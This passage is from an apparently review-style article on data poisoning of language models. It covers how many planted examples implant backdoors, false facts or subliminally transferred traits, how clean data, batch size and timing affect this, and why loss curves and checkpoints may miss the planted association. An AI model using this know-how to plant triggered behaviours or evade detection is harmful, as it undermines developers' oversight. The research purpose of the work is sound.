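The share of false texts could matter here because the clean examples contradicted them, like Worden's negative examples. The web pages in the synthetic document experiments mostly didn't contradict the false documents, so the shares would not be directly comparable.

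With four texts per training step and 12,000 steps, each fact appeared in about 900 texts. About 90 of these were false in the run with 10% false texts, and about 460 in the run with 50%. Raising the share of false texts increased their number and reduced the number of true ones, so the experiment cannot separate these effects. When all the texts were false, preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 80 texts per fact. Slocum and colleagues needed far more, at least 2,000 documents, but preferring one of two answers is a much easier test than using a fact in other tasks.

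Training on the false texts also made the 7-billion-parameter model much worse at an unrelated task, choosing sensible endings for everyday situations. Its scores on tests of truthfulness and harmlessness mostly stayed the same. Its score on a test of formal logic rose, which Churina and colleagues do not explain. Training only on true texts had little effect on any of these scores.

This control does not prove that the false beliefs themselves spread. As in Peng and colleagues' equations, false texts should change the parameters more than true ones, and the larger changes may damage other abilities. Late in training, the models still gave the false answers, but their justifications broke down into fragments and repeated phrases, which looks more like general damage than the spread of false beliefs.

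In Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but more of their errors were ambiguous and fewer were the planted answer. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on English documents and found no such weakening when they asked about the implanted facts in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Their main model was ten times the size of the largest one in *Layer of Truth* and was trained on more varied documents, but neither study tested which difference mattered.

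## Experiments that vary planted and clean examples separately

Churina and colleagues could not separate the effect of the number of planted examples from the effect of their share of the training data. To do that, researchers have to hold one fixed while they change the other. Few did so before 2025, and many reported the size of an attack only as a share of the training data.

Souly and colleagues describe two earlier results. In 2023, Alexander Wan and colleagues found that 100 planted examples were enough to make T5, an older Google model, treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues reported that controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to plant several kinds of behaviour. They trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so 0.1% was always the same number of planted tokens. Their result was therefore equally compatible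 with needing a fixed number of planted tokens or a fixed percentage.

Developers usually train larger models on more text, commonly about 20 tokens per parameter, so a fixed share of 0.1% means far more planted text for a larger model.

### Fixed counts in models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained versions with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random through the training data. They trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

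The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 or 500, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200.

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could have cancelled out in the comparison between sizes. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text are a better test, because they vary the clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. The amount of clean text made little difference there too, though fourfold is a much narrower range.

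### How the planted examples are spread through training

Training 72 models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints from many stages of its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and trained the model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

The share of planted examples in these runs ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers varied it by changing how many planted examples went into a batch (the group of examples used for each parameter update) and how often batches with planted examples appeared. Runs with different shares reached similar success rates after processing the same number of planted examples, although the runs with low shares had processed far more clean text by then.

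Models needed more planted examples to learn the association when each batch contained many of them. A hundred planted examples produce two updates at 50 per batch, but 50 updates at two per batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data, regardless of how many planted examples contribute to each update.

They also tested whether earlier training on clean text offers any protection. They gave ten batches made up entirely of planted examples to versions of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. All three switched to German reliably after about four of these batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean data had no visible effect.

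Four full batches contain about 4,100 examples, many more than the 250 documents that worked in the main experiment. The difference in behaviours may explain part of the gap, but the gap also fits the finding about packed batches. The required count is "near-constant" in the sense that it barely depends on the amount of clean data, but it can still differ between setups.

### Fixed counts in fine-tuning

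Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with requests it would normally refuse, but only when a trigger was present. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each set contained equal numbers of planted examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and the rest were harmless instructions. Increasing the total a hundredfold had little effect on the number of planted examples needed.

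To measure how little, the researchers searched for simple formulas that fitted their results. For Llama they obtained

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of planted examples. As β grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 planted examples in a training set of 1,000, and about 34 in one of 100,000. If the share had to stay constant, 30 would become 3,000.

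The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well and that small changes in the data could produce a different formula, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern of very slow growth.

The order of the examples mattered more than the amount of clean data. Mixing the planted examples randomly among the clean ones worked best. Putting them all at the end worked with 100 or more planted examples but not with 20. Putting them all at the start was mostly ineffective, because the clean training that followed gradually erased the association. Yet 20 planted examples at the start could be enough, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

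*SilentCall* varied the numbers of planted and clean examples independently across 161 fine-tuning runs. It also found that the number of planted examples mattered, rather than their share of the training data. The minimum of 750 planted examples mentioned earlier was the same at every level of clean data tested.

Souly and colleagues planted only fairly simple reactions to one fixed phrase, so their results leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. They also tested with the same trigger they used in training, so they did not measure whether an association spreads to unseen subjects, for example from Lyon to Toulouse.

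### A behaviour that depended on the share

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got the opposite result with a behaviour that had no trigger. They built on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs that seem unrelated to it. For example, they told the teacher to favour Catholicism while it wrote short answers to everyday requests. They discarded answers that visibly referred to the topic and trained the student on the rest. They then asked the student 50 questions about its favourite things and counted how often it named Catholicism.

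A training set with 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one with 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean examples. Planted examples made up 40% of both sets. Draganov and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on this share rather than on the number of planted examples, and they note the contrast with Souly and colleagues.

The evidence covers only two training set sizes, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. It is also unclear how strong the two matching effects were. Draganov and colleagues write in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), a post about the same work, that a half-and-half mixture of their most effective planted examples and clean ones had no effect. If that applies to the same runs, the two mixtures with 40% planted examples may have been equally ineffective.

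Even then, the clean data clearly had an effect. Without any clean examples, five thousand of the most effective planted examples led the student to name Catholicism more than half the time. *Homeopathic Learning* mentions a similar result from an earlier experiment on subliminal learning, where taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the transfer.

The kind of request also mattered. The most effective planted examples answered open-ended requests, such as a request for a story. Answers to moderately open-ended requests produced the trait less than 20% of the time. Both sets had 5,000 planted examples and a planted share of 100%, so neither the number nor the share explains the difference.

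### Clean examples that strengthen an association

Clean data had little effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments and weakened the planted trait in *Phantom Transfer*. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the planted examples created an association only when combined with clean data.

This experiment also passed a trait from a teacher to a student, but with a trigger. The teacher, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German, continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. The same model without those instructions wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. After training on the lists, the student answered ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

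| Planted lists | Clean lists | German replies to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | at most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 70% |
| 650 | 100,000 | 33% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 18% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0% |

Training on 5,000 planted lists alone had no effect, but a student model trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones replied in German 72% of the time. It always replied in English to users with other names.

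Each run made ten passes over its data, so adding clean lists also meant more training. To check whether the extra training explained the result, the researchers trained a student on the 5,000 planted lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. It still never answered in German. Removing the names from all the examples also reduced the rate to zero in nine settings, some of which had reached more than 90% with the names.

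Repeating the examples was not necessary either. One pass over 50,000 planted and a million clean lists produced German replies 84% of the time. Ten passes over a tenth as many lists produced them 72% of the time in one set of runs and 77% in another.

The 58.7% peak reported earlier, with 30% planted in a training set of 30,000 examples, comes from one set of runs. A second set with newly generated data peaked at 46.0% with 35% planted, so the height and position of the peak are both uncertain. The low rates at the smallest and largest planted shares are more reliable, because they appeared in both sets and with teachers that answered in Spanish or French.

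### The minimum of about 500

The table suggests a threshold between 400 and 500 planted lists, but not a sharp one. In three more runs with 500 planted and 100,000 clean lists, the highest rates were 30%, 0% and 0%.

The minimum also seems to depend on the batch size. With 500 planted lists, the student did not learn the association when trained in batches of 64 or fewer, even though smaller batches meant more updates. The association began to appear when a batch contained roughly one planted list on average. The minimum of 500 applies to batches of 128. Gemma-3-4b-it, the other model in the study, needed a few thousand planted lists.

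With 1,500 planted lists, the highest rate was between 42% and 62% for every number of clean lists tried, up to 400,000. Once there were enough planted and clean lists, adding more clean ones made little difference, as Souly and colleagues had found.

Gemma also learned the association without clean data, from about 50,000 planted lists. With 100,000, it replied in German 54% to 84% of the time. Qwen3-8B did not learn the association from 100,000 planted lists alone.

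### Which clean examples work

The German replies depended on the clean examples resembling the planted ones. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German replies disappeared. Replacing half lowered the rate of German replies from 34% to 28% or 10%, depending on where the new answers came from.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. An earlier study found that training on outdated bird names could give some models a 19th-century persona. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that 600 such names, given to a user called Michael, produced the persona in at most 10% of replies to him. After the researchers added 20,000 current bird names given to other users, the rate rose to 72% for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Gemma.

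These rates are probably too high because the language model that judged the replies was lenient. A person checked 220 of the replies it had counted in a related set of Gemma runs, and only 55.5% had a coherent persona.

The most relevant result for unseen subjects comes from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers trained it to label digits from 0 to 4 as 7 when they carried a white patch in one corner. They tested it on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried the patch in training. After training with 500 planted images, the network labelled 9.8% of these images as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Every run had the same number of training steps, so longer training cannot explain the rise.

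Tests on the digits 0 to 4 help explain why. Without the clean images, the network also called 83.5% of these digits 7 when they had no patch. It had mostly learned to call those digits 7 regardless of the patch. That rule no longer fit the training data once the clean images were added, so the network linked the label to the patch and applied it to other digits that had the patch. Adding 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead did not help, because those images don't show whether a 3 is labeled 7 because of its shape or because of the patch.

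The language experiments used two fairly small models and mostly trained them with LoRA. Nobody tested the effect in pretraining. The effect depended on the optimiser, the method that turns errors into parameter changes. The models learned the German association with AdamW, a standard optimiser, but not with plain gradient descent.

### A formula for the effect of clean data

Clean data can help a learner tell two possible associations apart. Suppose every sentence about a green door comes from a travel brochure about France. The learner can't tell whether green goes with France or with brochures. Brochures about Italy that describe orange doors would settle the question, even though they don't mention France.

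In the number experiment, every planted list combines the task of continuing numbers with the name Michael. The student could attribute the German trait to either. *Homeopathic Learning* models this choice with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits the data while keeping its estimates small. The formula uses these quantities:

- n_p is the number of planted examples and n_c the number of clean examples.
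- q measures how closely the clean task resembles the planted one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.
- a is the resistance to linking the trait to the task, and c is the resistance to linking it to the trigger. Both are measured in examples, so a resistance of 50 has the same effect as 50 examples against the link.
- L is the fraction of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger.

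Let T be the fraction it attributes to the task. The planted examples show the whole trait, which counts as 1, and the clean examples show none. The regression chooses L and T to minimise

n_p(1 − T − L)² + q·n_c·T² + a·T² + c·L²

The first term penalises failure to reproduce the trait on planted examples. The second penalises showing it on clean examples, and the last two penalise any departure from the original model. At the minimum,

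n_p(1 − T − L) = (a + q·n_c)T = cL

This gives T = cL/(a + q·n_c), and the part of the trait that the student does not learn, 1 − T − L, equals cL/n_p. The three parts add up to 1, so

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The resistance c is much larger than a because the task shapes the whole prompt and response, while the trigger is only a name. The paper illustrates the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With q = 1, the trait divides as follows.

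| Planted | Clean | Not learned | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

With 5,000 planted lists alone, the student learns to associate nearly all of the trait with the task. Ordinary questions don't involve continuing numbers, so the trait never appears in its answers to them. Adding clean lists makes the task a poor explanation for the trait and shifts most of the trait to the trigger. With only 500 planted lists, the task is just as poor an explanation, but there are too few planted lists to overcome the resistance to the trigger. More clean data would not help, because L can never exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.25 here.

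If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 regardless of the amount of clean data. This matches the finding that general instructions did not produce German replies.

The Bayesian calculation treated text without the association as uninformative, and Worden likewise found that negative examples hardly change the number of positive ones needed. Neither account included a rival cue that is present in every planted example. Clean examples can provide evidence against that cue even when they provide no evidence about the association.

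### Where the formula fails

The constants in the formula are illustrative, and L is not a success rate. The paper assumes only that the trait appears more often as L rises, which cannot easily explain the sharp change near the minimum. Between 400 and 500 planted lists, L rises only from 0.21 to 0.25 while German replies rise from 0% to 18%, so some kind of threshold must lie between L and the visible behaviour.

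For a training set of fixed size, the formula predicts a peak at a planted share of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% when q is 1. The measured peaks at 30% and 35% would require a q of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which seems low for clean lists so similar to the planted ones.

The formula also gives an L near zero without clean data, however many planted examples there are, but Gemma learned from 50,000 planted examples alone. It implies that increasing both kinds of example always raises L. In another experiment, however, a teacher that behaved badly towards Michael passed this on in 70% of replies with 4,743 planted and 95,257 clean lists, but in only 26% with 150,000 of each. With the illustrative constants, the formula predicts that L would rise from 0.75 to 0.98.

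### Which differences could reconcile the results

The trigger probably explains much of the disagreement over whether the number of planted examples or their share of the training data matters, as a reader's comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggests. Clean data counteracts a broad change in behaviour because every clean example shows the model behaving normally in the same circumstances. It has much less effect on a reaction to a rare phrase that the clean examples never contain.

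The regression leads to the same conclusion. If clean examples of the same kind are plentiful, the last term in the formula almost vanishes and L is about 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the count. If there is no trigger, only the task can explain the trait, and the same minimisation gives

T = n_p / (n_p + q·n_c + a)

When q is 1 and a is small, this is almost exactly the planted share. It gives 0.396 for 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples, and 0.398 for 4,000 and 6,000. This version goes beyond the cases that *Homeopathic Learning* tested, but it also fits the results of Churina and colleagues. Their false facts had no trigger and appeared in the models' unambiguous answers roughly in proportion to their share of the texts.

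A side experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* comes close to a direct test. Training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice led Qwen3-8B to give harmful answers to 19% to 25% of unrelated questions. Mixing in 30,000 clean examples lowered the rate to between 3% and 6%, about the same as the model's 4.8% before this training. When the planted examples carried a trigger, the model trained with the same amount of clean data still gave harmful answers to 49% to 54% of questions with the trigger.

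That trigger was an instruction to behave badly, which may have contributed to the high rate. With a meaningless tag as the trigger and 6,000 planted examples, the rate was still 39% to 44%. Clean data removed the untriggered behaviour but not the triggered behaviour, though there were only two to four runs of each kind.

Both experiments used a trigger, so the trigger cannot explain why clean data was essential for the German lists but made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that Souly and colleagues' training data always included text that contrasted with the planted behavior. The Llama training sets included refusals without the trigger, and the clean examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar questions with English answers. In pretraining, the planted documents began with ordinary text and changed only after the trigger. These experiments may therefore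 have started with enough contrast, at the point where the results for the number lists levelled off.

How strongly each planted example shows the behaviour may also matter. Souly and colleagues' examples showed it openly, while a list of numbers gives only a faint hint of German. This could explain why the lists needed about one planted example per batch. By contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages from 90 or fewer planted examples among 100,000. Each batch held a single example, so more than 99.9% of the batches contained no planted example.

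Part of the confusion arises because "clean" describes examples with very different effects. Unrelated text has little effect on a triggered association, similar text without the trigger can strengthen it, and text that opposes the behaviour can quickly weaken it. Souly and colleagues trained their altered GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these examples, none containing the trigger, reduced the rate of switching to German from a high level to below 30%.

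No experiment has yet varied the trigger, the kind of clean data, and the numbers of planted and clean examples together. Adding a trigger to the Catholicism examples of Draganov and colleagues would be a useful start. If the trigger is what keeps additional clean examples from weakening the association, 2,000 planted examples should work about as well among 30,000 clean ones as among 3,000.

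## Learning curves and the speed of acquiring unwanted associations

To find out when an association forms, researchers test copies of the model saved during training, known as checkpoints. Comparing only finished models shows whether the association formed, but not when. The learning curve across checkpoints often stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply. This makes it harder to determine how many examples are needed to implant an association, and it limits how early a developer could notice an unwanted one.

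### Three phases of learning facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current city. They expressed each attribute through 25 sentence templates. For each person, they trained on 20 of these templates and tested on the other five, to separate knowledge from memorisation.

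The measure of knowledge was the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. A model that knows the list of 200 universities but nothing about individuals gives the right one a probability of 1 in 200, for a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. Only a model that has learned something about particular people can get a loss below this "no knowledge" baseline.

The models went through three phases. First, they quickly learned which answers were possible and reached the baseline. They then stayed there for a long time, with almost no correct answers. Finally, they began to link people to their attributes, and accuracy rose.

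The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. In the standard setup, the model trained on biographies of 64,000 people for 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies in each batch. Each person therefore appeared about once every 500 steps, or 32 times in total. Doubling the number of people doubles the gap between appearances. If the plateau also doubles in length, each person has appeared the same number of times when it ends.

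A near-constant number of exposures fits one explanation from Zucchet and colleagues, that a model needs several biographies of the same person to learn that the attributes belong to that person. It also resembles the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. But the other biographies here differ from ordinary clean text because they all teach the same skill, recalling facts from names.

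### What changes during the plateau

The model changes during the plateau even though its answers do not improve. To predict where someone studied, the model has to attend to the person's name. Until it does, gradient descent spreads its corrections over irrelevant words.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by saving one model's attention patterns at several stages and imposing them on a second model trained from scratch. When the patterns came from after the first model's plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, because at that stage the first model attended mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute.

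In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the first Pythia checkpoint that could do a task and copied 16 of its attention patterns into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the improvement. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that attention improves gradually before the loss suddenly drops. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) adds that a correct answer depends on several tokens. A model may learn most of them with no visible gain in accuracy, which jumps when the model learns the last one.

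Mentioning a few people more often than the rest can shorten the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues made the i-th person's frequency proportional to i^(−α), so everyone was equally common when α was 0. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the first person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth. Training on a small group before adding everyone else also helped, apparently because the model could reuse the recall mechanism it had built for the first group.

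A large pretrained model already has such mechanisms, so it may learn a new association with little or no plateau. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on one group of people after another, it learned later groups more easily, until the falling learning rate slowed training. A long plateau in a small model trained from scratch is therefore weak evidence that a pretrained model would also learn slowly.

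### Confident errors and damaged memories

As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data. The attributes were random, so the best response to an unfamiliar name is to treat all 200 universities as equally probable. A model that instead gives one university a probability of 60% and divides the rest evenly has an average loss of about 6.2, which is worse than the 5.3 of a model that has learned no facts about anyone.

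The models were less confident about these people than about those in training, so confidence partly separates the two groups. But a confident answer about an unseen subject does not show that an association has generalised, because the models answered confidently here even though no rule existed. In Mehri and Schütze's animal experiment, by contrast, a real rule linked Munich to "crab".

Zucchet and colleagues took a model trained on biographies of one group of people and fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original group collapsed within roughly a hundred steps, long before it had learned much about the new people. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original group helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

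The attention patterns barely changed during this collapse, so the damage probably occurred in the feed-forward layers, where transformers store much of their factual knowledge. A simple network with no attention layers showed the same behaviour when it learned to match random pairs. Further training on people the model already knew slightly did not cause this damage. In one such run, accuracy on 120,000 rarely mentioned people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

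These results come from fine-tuning on new people alone or with some replay of the old ones. A few planted texts among many clean ones would change the training data much less. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why they saw more forgetting than Chang, Park and colleagues, who inserted fictional passages into OLMo's ordinary pretraining.

### How averages conceal sudden changes

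Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained the same 124-million-parameter model five times with different random seeds and tracked its predictions for a million tokens that were not in its training data. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on single examples often dropped or rose suddenly, and the models sometimes lost predictions they had learned. They learned frequent tokens earlier and forgot them less.

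The timing of these changes was similar across the five runs. An example's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other examples' curves. The five seeds in Zucchet and colleagues' main experiment also gave similar results.

Baherwani and colleagues found much larger differences between seeds. They tested ten versions of each of five small Pythia models on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a step that varied with the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten versions of the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models did. They recorded when the right answer became the most probable one, which is more sensitive to small differences in timing than comparing smoothed curves. They tested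 general abilities rather than planted associations, but *SilentCall* found that seeds also matter for backdoors near the threshold.

Suppose researchers train four models with the same number of planted examples in each of two experiments:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Experiment B | 48% | 52% | 47% | 53% | 50% |

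If the threshold is an 80% success rate, half the runs in experiment A pass it and none in experiment B do. The average success rate in experiment A is 50%, but a developer who trains a single model under the same conditions is about equally likely to get the full association or none of it.

Averaging can also make abrupt learning look gradual. If ten runs each jump once from 0% to 100%, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000 and so on up to step 10,000, their average rises by 10 points every 1,000 steps.

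### Reading a threshold from a curve

Reading a threshold count from a curve over training steps requires converting steps into planted examples. Suppose a training set has a million texts, of which 250 are planted, and each step uses a batch of 256. The average batch contains 256 × 250 / 1,000,000 = 0.064 planted texts, so one appears about every 16 steps. One pass over the data takes 3,906 steps.

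Suppose the planted texts are about green station doors in France, and the researchers test five checkpoints on unseen French cities:

| Step | Planted texts processed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 51 | 2% |
| 1,600 | 102 | 4% |
| 2,400 | 154 | 12% |
| 3,200 | 205 | 71% |
| 3,906 | 250 | 93% |

The model passes 50% somewhere between 154 and 205 planted texts. Linear interpolation gives 187, but the data don't justify that precision, because the model could have learned the association abruptly at any point in the interval.

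The curve also doesn't prove that a separate run with 187 planted texts would reach 50%, because that run would spread the texts further apart and the learning rate would be different when each one arrived. The effect on the result may be small, since Anthropic's curves for 250 and 500 planted documents were close together when plotted against the number of them processed.

The definition of the threshold also matters. Chang, Tu and Bergen say that a model has acquired an example when its surprisal at the right token, measured in bits, is halfway between that of random guessing and the lowest it ever reaches. With their vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a surprisal of 15.6 bits. If the model's lowest surprisal on an example is 10 bits, it "acquires" the example at 12.8 bits, when the right token has a probability of only about 1 in 7,000. This definition is useful for comparing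 when models learn different examples, but a model that has acquired an example in this sense may not give the right answer.

### Why a null result does not show safety at twice the count

If 100 planted texts fail to implant an association, 200 may still succeed. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the ideal learner's probability for the green hypothesis rose from 1% after four examples to 99% after eight, so an experiment that stopped at four would have found almost no effect.

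A few failed runs are also weak evidence about the number of training examples that the researchers did test. If each run succeeds with probability p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 53%, four runs would all fail about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, four failures therefore cannot rule out a success rate of about one half, and ten failures cannot rule out a rate of about one quarter.

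*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses survival analysis to study how long a model takes to learn each fact during fine-tuning. Survival analysis counts a fact that the model has not learned when training stops as "not learned yet" rather than "never learned". The same treatment would suit a planted association that had not appeared after 100 texts.

### Spacing and forgetting

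A model can forget a planted text while it trains on the clean texts that come before the next one. Chang, Park and colleagues spaced the repeated passages in their OLMo experiment 100 training steps apart. The probability of the correct words rose after each insertion, peaked within 50 steps, and then fell. An association accumulated only because each new exposure came before the previous gain had disappeared.

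To measure forgetting, they calculated the share of the improvement that remained t steps after the final peak:

R(t) = (log probability now − log probability before training on the passage) / (log probability at the peak − log probability before training on the passage)

R fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then very slow. A model loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

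The next table assumes, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in steps removes a quarter of the gain. It keeps 250 planted texts throughout.

| Texts in total | Batch size | Steps in one pass | Average gap in steps | Gain left after the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 256 | 3,906 | 16 | 70% |
| 10,000,000 | 256 | 39,063 | 156 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 31,250 | 125 | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,048 | 488 | 2 | 93% |

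Random shuffling makes the actual gaps uneven. In the first row, about 5% would be longer than 47 steps, and the longest would typically be around 95 steps.

If the gap between exposures is long enough, the model loses the whole gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long it trains. Chang, Park and colleagues call the gap at which this starts to happen the learnability threshold. It would be 10,000 steps under the assumption in the table, but they expect the real value to differ between facts.

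Batch size affects forgetting as well as the gap. When Chang, Park and colleagues reduced it from 2,048 to 128, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the estimated learnability threshold became dozens of times shorter. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) also found that smaller batches reduced word-for-word memorisation in billion-parameter models, especially of sequences that appeared more than 32 times. However, Souly and colleagues found that models need more planted texts when several share an update, so very large batches can also hinder learning.

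*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested spacing on a larger scale by inserting up to 256 copies of individual book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens remembered the inserted texts less well than models trained on 100 billion.

The timing of the copies mattered too. Wei and colleagues found that the final model did not remember copies inserted only in the first quarter of training, but remembered more when the copies were inserted only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces real facts through pretraining, likewise found that frequency alone does not explain when models learn and forget them.

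The result on corpus size seems to conflict with the near-constant number of examples that Souly and colleagues found. The trigger may again explain part of the difference. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Hedderich (2026) found that the Pythia models forget repeated sequences because other training texts push the parameters in conflicting directions, so these sequences need more copies. Slow forgetting may also make the effect of corpus size hard to detect. Under the assumption in the table, four times as much clean text would erase only another 15% of each gain, which might not be enough to make a successful backdoor fail.

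Occasional repetition can also preserve what a model has learned. *When to Review* (2026) retrains a model on old examples when it begins to forget them, and recovers knowledge that ordinary continued training destroys. If an error keeps reappearing in new web text, a model could retain it in the same way without anyone planning it.

### Shortcuts learned during fine-tuning

Some unwanted associations form because a cue happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created such a cue in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They pretrained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

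Pretraining largely determined whether the models relied on this shortcut. When only 0.1% of the pretraining examples of this task involved counting b's, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. Models pretrained on more examples of counting b's learned the real skill, provided that the shortcut sometimes failed in the fine-tuning data.

The shortcut needed little new learning because it reused an existing skill. The model's accuracy at counting a's fell quickly during fine-tuning, but with a low learning rate the model kept the underlying ability. Jain and colleagues could restore its counting by removing just 5 to 15 neurons. They call the small change that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper".

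Retraining also brought skills back quickly. Models with enough earlier practice at counting b's could count a's again after 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with little practice took about 3,000 steps, and models pretrained to count b's instead of a's took 4,500. These numbers are for recovering an old skill, and learning a shortcut may take a different number of steps.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop writing plot twists, until only 12% of its stories had one. A second model, which had never been trained on stories with twists, also included one in 12% of its stories. They then trained both models on stories with twists.

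| Steps of further training | Twists supposedly removed | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

A test of the stories alone could not distinguish the two models at the start, but the difference was large after 30 steps. An unwanted association that fine-tuning seems to have removed could return just as quickly if later training happens to encourage it.

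### What monitoring would reveal in time

The overall training loss would probably not reveal a planted association. Suppose the loss on each of 250 planted texts falls from 3 to 1 as the model learns them. In a set of a million texts, the average loss falls by 0.0005. Even in a batch of 256 that contains one planted text, the average falls by only 0.008, which would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between batches. The loss on the planted texts alone would show the change clearly, but a developer who could identify those texts could delete them instead.

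General ability tests would not help much either, since Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the models trained on the inserted texts. A held-out test has to include prompts about the association itself, with the trigger if there is one.

Some kinds of test detect an association earlier than others. In one of Wei and colleagues' comparisons, a test based on the model's loss detected memorisation of inserted Wikipedia passages after four copies, while a test of exact recall needed 16. *The Future of Facts* found that models become able to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, in a consistent order across model families. A developer who tests only recall or only recognition could therefore miss an association that the other test would reveal.

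Checkpoints help only if they are close together and continue until the end of training. In the railway example, the checkpoint at step 1,600 would look safe, with 4% correct answers, but the association would appear in the second half of training. Chang, Tu and Bergen saved checkpoints every 100 steps at first but every 25,000 by the end, a gap long enough to fit the whole railway run six times. A clean result also doesn't show what a model will learn from later texts, which is a serious limitation if models remember late texts best.

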